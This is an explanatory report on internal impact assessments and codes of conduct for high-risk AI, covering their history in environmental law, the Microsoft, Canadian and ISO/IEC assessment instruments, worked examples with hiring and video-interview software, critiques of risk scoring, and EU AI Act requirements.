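# Internal impact assessments and codes of conduct for high-risk AI development

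## What are impact assessments and codes of conduct for AI?

An AI impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may affect and how, and it includes measures to prevent the harms identified. A code of conduct is a written set of rules that a company, a profession or a group of companies commits to following. Many proposals for governing AI call for developers of risky systems to have both, and to put a review team in charge of them. The team carries out, checks or approves the assessment, and its members come from several disciplines, such as engineering, law, social science and the trade in which customers will use the system. The work should happen *ex ante*, before the company releases or uses the system.

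*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) defines impact assessment as systematically identifying an AI system's potential benefits, risks and mitigations (changes to the system or its use that make a harm less likely or less severe). The definition in *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study by the New York research institute Data & Society, also includes assigning responsibility for the impacts. This matters because nobody has a reason to act on a listed risk if no one is responsible for it.

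Data & Society also distinguishes impacts from harms. If a hiring program makes more errors about women than about men, the difference in error rates is an impact, which an assessor can measure. The harm is that a woman unfairly misses out on a job. The measurement is only a proxy for the harm, so assessors have to work out what could go wrong for people before they decide what to measure.

Suppose a company is building software that ranks job applicants. Its code of conduct sets a numerical limit on how much more often a hiring product may wrongly reject qualified women than qualified men, and the company can't sell a product that exceeds it. Early in the project, the review team (an engineer, an employment lawyer, a psychologist and a former recruiter) lists the people the ranking could affect. The recruiter points out that parents who stayed at home with small children have gaps in their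 employment history. The engineer tests the software and finds that it ranks such applicants lower, and that most of them are women. As a mitigation, the team proposes removing employment gaps from the data used for ranking, and the engineer tests again. If the difference is still above the limit, the company can't sell the product yet. Without the code, the team would have to argue with the sales department about whether to delay the product.

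The former recruiter is included because, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), computer scientists working alone end up making value-laden choices as they build a system, and often find those choices hard to explain to senior managers.

### What "high-risk" means, and who is responsible

The term "high-risk AI" refers to two kinds of system. People use the first kind to make consequential decisions about others, such as whom to hire or who gets a loan. Its risk comes from how it is used. Much the same statistical technique can rank films for a viewer or applicants for an employer, but only ranking applicants can deprive someone of a livelihood. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, therefore list the uses that count as high-risk.

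The other kind is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its risk comes from its capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or giving expert help to someone who wants to make a weapon. A list of uses doesn't help much in assessing this risk, since the same model may draft letters for one customer and write attack code for another.

The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds an AI system, and the deployer uses it. One organisation can be both, as when a bank writes its own credit-scoring program, but often several companies are involved: one trains a frontier model, another builds a hiring tool on top of it, and an employer buys the tool. Each knows something the others don't. The model's developer knows how it trained the model, for example, and the employer knows who applies and what happens to them afterwards. The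 law also divides the duties. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights before use. Knowledge can easily get lost between the companies, and the policy institute Chatham House warns that there may be no system for passing the developer's risk assessment on to the deployer.

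### Audits, capability tests and model cards

Three other practices often turn up beside impact assessments, and people mix up the names.

An audit usually reviews a system after a period of use. For example, Chatham House reports that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms the Dutch government was using and found that six failed its requirements on matters such as privacy, bias and governance. An impact assessment usually considers a system that is not yet in use. These differences in timing don't always hold, because some impact assessments take place after something has gone wrong and some audits take place during development. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) reports a further distinction, that an algorithm audit has the narrower job of establishing how a system works and whether its makers have described it accurately.

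A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) defines red teaming, a related method, as adversarial stress testing to bring out vulnerabilities, which means that people attack the system on purpose to see where it fails. Both provide evidence for an impact assessment, but they don't show who would use the ability, against whom, or what obstacles they would face.

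A model card is a short document that developers publish with a model, covering how they trained it, what they intend it for and how well it performs. Its readers are mostly other engineers. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites a study which found that developers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, tended to fill in the training details on their cards but neglect evaluations and environmental effects. An impact assessment has to address a model's effects on people, which even a complete model card doesn't cover.

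Technical measurements cannot replace the wider study because a system can do as much harm by working exactly as its makers intended as by failing. Data & Society calls this the "specification dilemma". An accuracy test would detect the kind of face recognition error that may lead to a wrongful arrest, but not the harm done when an error-free system frightens people away from a demonstration.

### From environmental law to AI

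AI impact assessments are modeled on a US environmental statute, the National Environmental Policy Act. Congress passed it in December 1969, after the political scientist Lynton Caldwell had urged senators to include an "action-forcing" mechanism. According to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), it was the first federal law to use the "impact statement" approach. Before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official must write a detailed statement. It covers the project's expected effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently commit. Other agencies comment on the statement, and the public can see both the statement and the comments.

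The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the act does not oblige agencies to choose the greener option, so an agency may report that a road will ruin a wetland and still build the road. The procedure had force because opponents could sue over a missing or inadequate statement. ACUS notes that agencies frequently lost these suits, after which the project had to stop until the agency had completed an adequate statement.

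The US system of environmental review is weaker now than when AI researchers borrowed from it. In the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the White House finished abolishing the government-wide rules, dating from 1978, for carrying out the act. Bloomberg Law's *White House Finalizes Overhaul of Environmental Permitting Rules* (2026) points out that those rules had prescribed, among other things, how to involve the public. The act remains in force, and agencies are writing their own procedures. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told lower courts to give agencies' environmental reviews substantial deference.

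The idea had spread to other fields long before that. The US E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to write and publish privacy impact assessments when they launched or changed a process that handles personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation extended a similar duty to private companies for risky uses of personal data. Human rights impact assessments have a different origin. Companies commission them, usually from outside firms, to learn how their operations affect the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Watkins and colleagues report that Facebook and Google have both commissioned them for their own products.

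In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, proposed a procedure for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz et al., 2018). It covers any "automated decision system" that an agency uses or wants to acquire. The agency first publishes its own definition of that term, which must be wide enough to include a program that assigns children to schools but narrow enough to exclude a spell-checker. It then discloses each system and its purpose, assesses the likely effects on fairness, justice and due process, and plans how outside researchers will get access once the system is running. The public comments on all of this before the agency commits itself. Anyone who thinks the assessment is inadequate can go to an oversight body or, if that fails, to court. The agency repeats the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

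Reisman and colleagues want impact assessments to prevent failures like the one in New Orleans, where the data-analysis company Palantir gave the police its software for free. Because there was no ordinary purchase, the city council had little occasion to notice. After reporters uncovered the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues argue that an assessment before deployment would have raised the objections earlier, and the city might have rejected the system. They want assessments to cover every system an agency acquires, whether or not it pays for it.

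### What changed when companies took it over

Selbst (2021) points out in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that the 1969 National Environmental Policy Act covered private projects needing federal money or a federal permit, so companies have been doing impact assessments for as long as governments have. But those companies needed an agency's approval, and the process was public. A company that assesses its own AI product usually does so in confidence, and no outsider has to approve the result.

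Most of AI Now's procedure does not apply when a firm assesses a system it is still designing. Firms rarely announce such systems, so there is no public notice and nothing for the public to comment on. Public comment matters because assessors overlook problems that the people affected would spot at once. Reisman and colleagues cite a highway plan in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. The residents eventually won a multimillion-dollar settlement. They would have had no document to contest if the highway had been a confidential product.

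Chatham House compared companies' self-assessments with full human rights assessments and found common omissions. Some companies look only at bias and privacy. Many stop assessing once the product is finished, and it is often unclear what effect the assessment had on the company's actions. Some appear to weigh risks against expected benefits, whereas a human rights assessment would require them to reduce the risks. Data & Society argues that a voluntary assessment is not accountability at all, because the assessor does not have to explain itself to a separate body that can demand changes.

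Keeping an impact assessment confidential has some advantages. The developer's staff know the system best, and they will probably write more frankly if competitors and reporters cannot read the result. A frontier developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model also has good reason not to publish the details. But these arguments justify less secrecy than companies sometimes want. Reisman and colleagues accept that parts of a system can be genuine trade secrets, though they think the system's existence, its purpose and the results of the assessment are unlikely to be.

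Selbst names two goals for impact assessments. One is to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects while they can still change it. The other is to leave a record of their decisions and reasons, from which regulators and the public can learn. A company can pursue the first goal in secret, but the record is of little use to the public if the company keeps it private.

### Acting early and knowing enough

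The design goal is easier to meet early in development. In the hiring example, an engineer can quickly drop employment gaps from the ranking while the software is still a prototype. Once dozens of employers have built their recruitment around it, the same change disrupts contracts and staff training, and past decisions may have to be reopened. Selbst cites a long-standing argument among designers that the earlier a project considers social values, the more likely the finished product is to reflect them.

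The early stage is also when people know least about how a technology will eventually be used. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known account of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can still steer it but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology and resist changing it. Taken literally, the dilemma would mean that any assessment is either too early to be more than guesswork or too late to change anything.

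*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on several decades of environmental and safety regulation, treats the dilemma as real but not absolute. Control has tended to work where people already understood how the harm occurs, even if the technology was new, as with a new engine that emits familiar pollutants. It has worked less well where the harm depends heavily on how people and institutions respond to the technology, and where the technology is a broad, loosely defined capability.

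This suggests that early assessment should work better for hiring systems than for frontier models. Discrimination in hiring is an old harm with known mechanisms, so an assessor can look for it in a prototype. A frontier model is a fairly clear example of a broad, loosely defined capability, and its developer cannot list in advance what millions of users will try. The article gives some reason for optimism about control. Civil aviation and nuclear power became safer than many had feared, partly because a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the risky facilities and could build in several layers of protection. Frontier development is also concentrated in a few companies, at least until one of them releases a model for anyone to download.

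The usual answer to the dilemma is to assess early and repeatedly. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* recommends updating the assessment after any material change in the model, its provider or the setting, and tracking errors, complaints and discriminatory outcomes between updates. This is sensible, but later assessments are only useful if the company is still willing to change something. Chatham House observes that many companies have no vocabulary or structure for discussing a technology's risks once they have decided to go ahead with it.

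## How is an impact assessment carried out, step by step?

Most companies that assess their AI systems go through roughly the same stages. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) reports what the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, learned from more than 60 companies through a workshop, meetings and interviews. Once something triggers an assessment, the companies typically gather information about the model and the system around it, weigh risks against benefits, and then choose and test measures to manage the risks. The companies took part anonymously, and Berrick mostly writes of "many" or "some" companies without giving counts, so the study is better evidence of which practices exist than of how common they are.

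Three published instruments give more detailed instructions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form for the company's own product teams, and its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) explains how to fill it in. Canadian federal departments that automate administrative decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), gives guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The law firm CMS notes in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that the standard doesn't require certification.

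To see how the steps work, suppose a company is building software that conducts first-round job interviews by video. A synthetic voice asks the candidate six questions. The software transcribes the answers, and a language model from an outside supplier scores them. Another component rates the candidate's facial expressions for "enthusiasm". The recruiter then receives a ranked list of candidates and decides whom to invite to a second interview.

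The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat bought access to a platform called Knockri to run and assess interviews in a pilot project, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*. The interviews use only audio, and the Secretariat wrote that it did not intend the pilot to replace in-person interviews later in the process.

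### Screening

A full assessment takes a lot of staff time, so many organisations first do a short screening to find out whether a system needs one. The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard suggests using a briefer version of the assessment for this. An organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should define that term in writing, because otherwise each team can decide that its own product doesn't qualify.

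Microsoft requires an assessment for every AI system and screens them to find those that need extra review. A team checks whether any use or misuse of its system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The interview software meets the first condition because the form lists access to employment. The team then has to report the system to the company's Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* says that an employee with a special role in responsible AI gathers the facts and looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is none, the case goes to a specialist working group.

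Some companies save work by covering several similar uses with one assessment. Berrick found little guidance on when two uses are similar enough. One assessment might reasonably cover interviews for shop assistants and warehouse staff, but probably not interviews for nurses, whose answers involve clinical vocabulary that a speech recogniser may get wrong.

### Describing the system and its uses

Next the team describes what it is building, in language that a reviewer from another department can follow. Under Microsoft's procedure, the team states who will use the system, for what purpose and where for each intended use. One intended use of the interview software could be "Recruiters at large British retailers use the ranking to choose candidates for a second interview." The team answers a separate set of questions for each use, because the same feature can harm different people in different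 settings.

The form also has fields for regions and languages, which can reveal gaps early. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand public body, filled in the *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* for a chatbot on its website. The completed form lists spoken English as an output and fluent spoken Māori as a possible future feature.

The team then lists uses that it did not design the system for. An employer might use the interview software to decide which existing staff to promote, or a recruiter with 400 applicants and one afternoon to review them might reject everyone below a certain rank without reading their answers. The recruiter's shortcut is an example of what ISO/IEC calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the developer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable behaviour of the intended users. Microsoft also has teams consider deliberate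 attackers, and suggests that they think like a hacker or imagine a very negative news story about the system.

At this stage, the team can save a lot of later work by checking whether the system's output represents what they think it represents. Microsoft's guide gives the example of smiling, which is not a realistic measure of emotion because emotion is an internal state. This is a strong objection to the "enthusiasm" component. Even if it detected smiles equally accurately on every face, it would still not measure enthusiasm.

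Much of the information the team needs may belong to somebody else. The interview company would like to know whether its supplier trained and tested the language model on transcripts of people who speak English as a second language. Berrick found that many companies have trouble getting such answers, for several reasons:

- The supplier may not know, since training datasets are very large and their sources often don't document biases.
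- The supplier may treat the information as a trade secret.
- The customer's contact may be a salesperson or lawyer who can't answer technical questions.
- A vendor in the middle may never have received the information from the model's developer.

Several companies told the Forum that suppliers had begun to share more, partly through model cards. One said it persuaded suppliers by citing legal obligations in its sector and the damage that secrecy could do to their reputation. This probably works best for customers such as banks, whose regulators expect them to question suppliers. Berrick recommends asking fewer questions, finding someone technical at the supplier, and considering another product if that fails. The interview company can also test the model on its own recordings, which would show how well the model handles particular accents, though not what else is in the training data.

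Berrick also notes that organisations may look less closely at models from well-known suppliers. That is understandable but risky, because a supplier's general reputation is weak evidence of how its model scores a candidate who stammers.

### Finding the people affected and the harms

Microsoft calls the table of affected people, benefits and harms one of the most important parts of the assessment. Its guide separates people who deal with the system directly from people it affects indirectly. For the interview software, the first group includes candidates, recruiters, the employer's managers, and anyone who tries to cheat. The second group includes candidates' families and, in a town with one large employer, much of the local community.

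The entry "candidates" is too broad to be useful. In the guide's worked example, a hospital uses AI to predict how long patients will stay, and the team lists emergency and scheduled surgery patients separately because the predictions are less accurate for emergencies. The interview team should split up its candidates for the same reason, since those who stammer, speak English as a second language, are deaf, or have a poor internet connection could all get worse results than others.

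The hospital team leaves out past patients, reasoning that the system can't affect them because it was trained on anonymised data. The interview company should check its own training data before doing the same. If it trained the software on old interview videos, the people in them may still be recognisable and may never have agreed to this use.

Identifying possible harms is harder than identifying the people a system affects. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) at Nokia Bell Labs found that AI practitioners had difficulty imagining realistic risks when they had to sort them by "individuals", "groups" and "societies", the categories in laws and standards. Grouping risks by their source was easier. Some risks come from the system's technical capability, as when the interview software mishears an answer.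 Others come from people's interaction with it, as when a recruiter trusts the ranking too much. Systemic risks come from wide use. If most retailers in a region buy the same interview software, a candidate whom it underrates may be unable to get a retail job anywhere nearby, even though each employer has made only one mistake.

### Rating the harms and choosing mitigations

The team now rates each harm. A common formula, which Berrick describes as prominent, multiplies the likelihood of a negative impact by its severity. Suppose the interview company rates severity from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (serious and lasting harm), and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). Under its rules, a product can't go on sale while any harm scores 10 or more. These are four of its entries, with made-up ratings:

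| Harm | People affected | Severity × likelihood | Proposed mitigation | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software mishears answers and scores them too low | Candidates who stammer or speak English as a second language | 4 × 4 = 16 | Candidates can correct the transcript or type their answers | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| The software treats a lack of smiling as a lack of enthusiasm | Candidates with facial paralysis, many autistic candidates, people from less expressive cultures | 4 × 5 = 20 | Remove the component and score only the transcript | Harm removed |
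| Recruiters reject low-ranked candidates without reading their answers | All candidates, especially those the software underrates | 4 × 4 = 16 | Recruiters must write a reason for each rejection | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Intruders copy the stored videos | Everyone whose interview is on the server | 5 × 2 = 10 | Delete each video after 30 days | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Removing the enthusiasm component is the most reliable of these mitigations, because it eliminates the source of the harm. Correcting transcripts makes the harm less likely. Deleting videos limits an intruder to a month of interviews instead of several years' worth, so the team lowers the severity, although deletion does little to make a breach less likely. Requiring a written reason is the weakest mitigation, because a busy recruiter can paste the same sentence each time.

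Microsoft has teams match each harm with a goal in its internal standard, and each goal comes with an expected mitigation. One of the guide's examples is hiring software that favours men because the developers trained it on historical data. The mitigation is to evaluate the data and the system, then modify the system to reduce the difference in how it treats men and women. If no goal covers a harm, the team has to discuss it and find its own mitigation. Matching harms to goals makes the work faster, although it could also encourage teams to settle for the nearest ready-made answer.

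### Judging the remaining risk and deciding on release

The last column of the table gives the company's estimate of the remaining risk, called residual risk. The estimate's accuracy depends on the quality of the tests behind it. Berrick found that companies often struggle to tell whether they have reduced a risk enough. Some risks have no standard measure, and a system may behave differently in use than in testing. The interview company might test its speech recognition on clear recordings from a quiet office, while real candidates answer on old phones in shared flats with traffic outside.

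Companies differ on how much remaining risk they accept, and some have different limits for different activities. One organisation told the Forum that it had no tolerance for cybersecurity risks but would accept some risk in lending to teenagers.

Now the company has to decide whether to release the software, change it, delay it or drop it. Three of the four harms are below the limit or gone, but careless rejection still scores 12, so the company can't sell the product as it is. The team proposes hiding the ranking until the recruiter has opened every candidate's answers, which would lower the likelihood to 2 and the score to 8. The sales department will probably object, because customers wanted the product to save them that reading.

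The instruments give less detail about who settles such a conflict. On Microsoft's form, reviewers confirm that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise, and at minimum the project's manager checks that it is complete. Neither confirmation means that the remaining risk is acceptable. The form leaves any further approvals to the organisation's own rules. The ISO/IEC standard, as CMS summarises it, calls for a procedure that specifies who signs off and when the organisation needs outside validation.

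Berrick found no common process for handling high-risk cases. Several companies send them to committees with members from legal, security, privacy and other teams, and sometimes the chief executive gets involved. Berrick also reports that when risk managers warn that a use of AI is very risky, leadership may ask them to focus on managing the risk instead. The assessment is then unlikely to stop the project, even if the form allows for that.

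### Reopening the assessment

An assessment describes a system at one moment. ISO/IEC lists changes that should make an organisation consider repeating it, including changes in the system's intended use, users, data or performance, in the law, and in where the organisation operates. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change. Microsoft requires an update at least once a year, for each new intended use, and before each new stage of release. Canadian departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. After that, they review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

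The change the interview company is most likely to miss is an update to the language model by its supplier. The company's own code stays the same, but the new version might score short answers lower than the old one. The company would need a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates, and a fixed set of test interviews to run on each new version.

A system can become unreliable when the world changes, even if the system itself stays the same. A compliance expert in the study by Bogucka and colleagues mentioned a national system for estimating the job prospects of different groups, which became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic. No one had listed this possibility among its limitations. Interview software would face a similar problem if candidates started reading out answers written by another AI. The scores would then partly measure who has the better AI, and the original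 evidence that they predict good employees would no longer apply.

### How the three instruments differ

All three cover the steps above, but they leave different amounts to the assessor's judgement.

| | Microsoft | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Mostly open questions and tables | 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, each with a weight | Guidance on setting up a process, with an example template |
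| Grading of risk | No total score; conditions that trigger extra review | Points, which put the system in one of four levels | The organisation sets its own thresholds |
| Consequence | Requirements from Microsoft's internal standard | Requirements that become stricter with the level | The organisation decides |
| Publication | Not part of the form | Departments must publish the final results | The organisation decides what to report outside |

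Microsoft's open questions suit unfamiliar products because a team can write down a harm that the form's designers never thought of. But two teams could describe the same product very differently, and there is no score to compare. The Canadian questionnaire's results are easier to compare and harder to negotiate, but its score covers only the factors included in its questions. ISO/IEC 42005 is the most flexible, so it guarantees the least. A company could follow it closely and still set its thresholds too high for any product to reach.

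### Calculating a Canadian score

Suppose a Canadian federal department wants to use the interview software. It answers the risk questions and gets these illustrative results:

| Area | Department's score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | 29 | 52 |
| Data | 27 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **92** | **169** |

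The questions on consultation and on measures to reduce risk give a separate mitigation score out of 77. If a department gets at least 80% of those points (62 or more), it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

Suppose this one gets 64:

- Mitigation: 64 ÷ 77 = 83%, so the deduction applies.
- Deduction: 15% of 92 = 13.8.
- Current score: 92 − 13.8 = 78.2.
- Share of the maximum: 78.2 ÷ 169 = 46%.

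Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. The software falls in Level II, "moderate impact". With 61 mitigation points, the department would have received no deduction, and the software's score of 92 out of 169, or 54%, would have put it in Level III, "high impact". In a real result that the Government of Canada published under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the deduction lowered a Level II system's score from 54 points to 46.

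The level determines what the department has to do. That Level II system required a review by at least one outside or government expert, and the department had to publish the review or a plain-language summary. For a Level I system, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list no peer review. Three mitigation points can therefore determine whether a system needs peer review. This gives a department close to the threshold a reason to look for three more points, and it may get them from whichever measure is easiest.

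Under these weights, a very harmful system can be rated moderate if its data raises few concerns. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact on people. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts it at Level II (moderate). Real systems with severe effects will usually score points in other areas too.

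Not knowing an answer can also lower the risk score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. For mitigation questions this is cautious, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit. For risk questions, a department that never found out how the supplier trained the model may get a lower risk score than one that found out and found a problem. Giving unknown risks the highest score would give departments a better incentive to find out. The questionnaire's managers keep revising it, and according to the World Privacy Forum (2024) they call it a work in progress.

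### What severity times likelihood hides

The Canadian tool adds up weighted answers, whereas many companies, including the interview company, multiply severity by likelihood. Multiplication is useful for ranking similar problems but becomes misleading when the harms are of different kinds.

In the interview company's table, misheard answers and stolen videos both score 8, even though a theft exposes everyone on the server at once and nobody can take the videos back. Misheard answers harm a few people at a time, and the company can fix the problem as complaints arrive. The severity scale also stops at 5, so the theft of a thousand videos and the theft of ten million could get the same score. If a frontier model might help someone cause mass casualties, multiplying severity by a low likelihood could give that risk the same score as a routine software fault. Frontier developers often use capability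 thresholds instead, which tie safeguards to what a model can do.

An average can hide a much higher risk to one group. Suppose 10,000 suitable candidates use the software, and 200 of them stammer. It wrongly rejects half of those 200 and 3% of the others. That makes 100 plus 294 wrongful rejections, or about 4% of all candidates. A team might well rate that as unlikely, even though a candidate who stammers has a 50% chance of being wrongly rejected. Microsoft's guide has teams consider whether the likelihood or the consequences of failure differ for marginalised groups, and the simplest remedy is to give each such group its own row and rating.

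Berrick found that companies have difficulty estimating likelihood, because a system's users and how they use it change over time, and because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses. A team often has only its own impression to go on. In the interview company's table, the difference between a 2 and a 3 for careless rejection decides whether the product can go on sale. Either number would be hard to prove wrong, and the people choosing between them may have a launch date to meet.

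Even an accurate probability can be misleading if nobody has specified what it refers to. If the software freezes and loses one interview in a thousand, a single candidate is unlikely to be affected, but a company running 500,000 interviews a year will almost certainly lose some, and should expect to lose about 500. The table above has the same flaw. It puts two likelihoods in one column as though they were comparable, but the likelihood of misheard answers refers to an interview with an affected candidate, while the likelihood of theft refers to a period of running the servers.

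A company can still rate risks. It can record severity and likelihood separately, state the evidence for each, and give a range when the evidence is thin. It can also send every harm with the highest severity to senior review, however unlikely it seems. This would have kept the video theft from being overlooked in the middle of the list.

### Designing and testing a template

Companies can choose from many templates but have little evidence on which ones work. Bogucka and colleagues cite a review that found 38 methods of AI impact assessment, which varied widely in topic and format. Few of the methods' creators had published an evaluation, though in one classroom test the template's design influenced how students perceived the risks.

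The Nokia Bell Labs team started from the EU's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary risk framework, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Two compliance experts helped them sort the relevant passages into topics, which gave them the first version of their template. They then held individual half-hour sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, revising the template after each batch. They stopped at the fifth version, when the sessions no longer revealed significant new problems.

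The assessment form has five sections: the system's use and the teams behind it, risks, mitigations, benefits, and governance. Each risk has a space for its likelihood and its level, which the assessor marks as high, medium or low. Developers respond to 32 short statements instead of starting with an empty form, and their answers go into the matching sections.

The study team tested it on an app that assists people in meetings. A researcher and a designer who had worked on the app responded to the statements, the study team arranged their answers into a report, and two compliance experts checked it. For comparison, the team wrote a second report with the three sections typical of existing templates: intended use, risks and mitigations. It had largely the same content, but it had no list of benefits and arranged the risks differently. Eight practitioners from the company and five compliance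 experts read both reports and rated them from 1 to 5 on twelve statements.

The readers found that the new report was more complete and covered the system and its impacts more broadly. They rated it highest for fit with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and lowest for fit with the AI Act. They found both reports very straightforward to use, and about equally so. One practitioner said the new report held enough information to convince her that the meeting app was high-risk. This is encouraging, since people don't often think of the products they build as high-risk.

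The test was small, and it measured opinions about a finished report. No participant had to fill in the template from scratch, and the researchers did not measure whether using it led anyone to find more harms or change the app. Unlike most engineers, the participants already knew the AI Act and the other frameworks. The paper describes the eight practitioners as new to the study, but their ages, fields and years of experience match those of the first eight people in the design sessions almost exactly. If they were the same people, they were rating a template they had helped to make.

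The participants' comments are perhaps more useful than the ratings. Six of them wanted software that would fill in parts of the report automatically. One compliance expert thought the biggest challenge was making sure teams have the skills and knowledge to complete an assessment, and wanted experts to guide and oversee them. Bogucka and colleagues add that a report can understate problems if employees are afraid to write down negative impacts.

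## When does the law require an assessment?

As of December 2026, laws that require companies to assess an AI system before selling or using it apply mostly to frontier models, whose developers already have such duties in the EU, California and South Korea. The rules for systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan are much weaker for now. The EU has postponed its rules until December 2027, Colorado repealed its rules before they took effect, and South Korea only tells companies to make an effort to assess these systems.

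In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment for some uses of AI. For example, an employer that wants software to rank job candidates will usually have to write one first, because the ranking evaluates people automatically and affects their livelihood. If the assessment shows a high risk that the employer can't reduce, the employer must consult the data protection authority before using the software.

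### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers

The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists product safety laws, and the Act covers AI used as a safety component in the products they regulate, as in robot-assisted surgery. The video interview software from the previous section falls under Annex III.

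The part of that software that rates faces for "enthusiasm" would almost certainly be illegal whatever an assessment found. The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates too.

For the rest of the software, Article 9 requires the developer to run a risk management process throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended.
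2. Estimate how serious these risks are, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Add any risks that show up in data from actual use.
4. Adopt measures against them.

Before the sale, the developer must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether it could harm children or other vulnerable groups. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define the word. The interview company's rule that no harm may score 10 or more is one possible definition, but a competitor could set the limit at 15.

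Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers technical information. This may leave out systemic risks, such as those that arise when most retailers in a region use the same interview software. The developer could argue that it has no control over how many employers buy its product.

The developer must then show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, the developer does this alone, through "internal control". It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it built the system as documented. Then it signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the system and registers it in an EU database. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones can need an outside assessor, and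 their developers can often avoid one by following official standards. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, a system that follows these standards is also presumed to comply.

A developer can decide that a system on the Annex III list isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see those reasons. The interview company couldn't use this exception, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

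If a developer breaks these rules, authorities can order it to correct the system or take the system off the market. They can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

### What some deployers must assess

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city council that buys the interview software must carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain doesn't have to, even though the software can wrongly reject the same candidate there. The supermarket still has other duties under the Act, such as ensuring human oversight and telling candidates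 about the system.

The council would have to describe:

- the hiring process in which it will use the software;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the software is likely to affect;
- the specific harms they could suffer, given what the developer has disclosed;
- how staff will oversee the software;
- what the council will do if a harm occurs, including how candidates can complain.

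The council may reuse an earlier assessment or one done by the developer, and it must update the assessment when any information in it changes. Article 27 doesn't require the council to consult candidates. The Act's preamble suggests involving affected groups and independent experts, but this isn't binding.

In November 2026, the Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the structure of Article 27, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and report the results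 to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises products on sale. The template will also have an online version.

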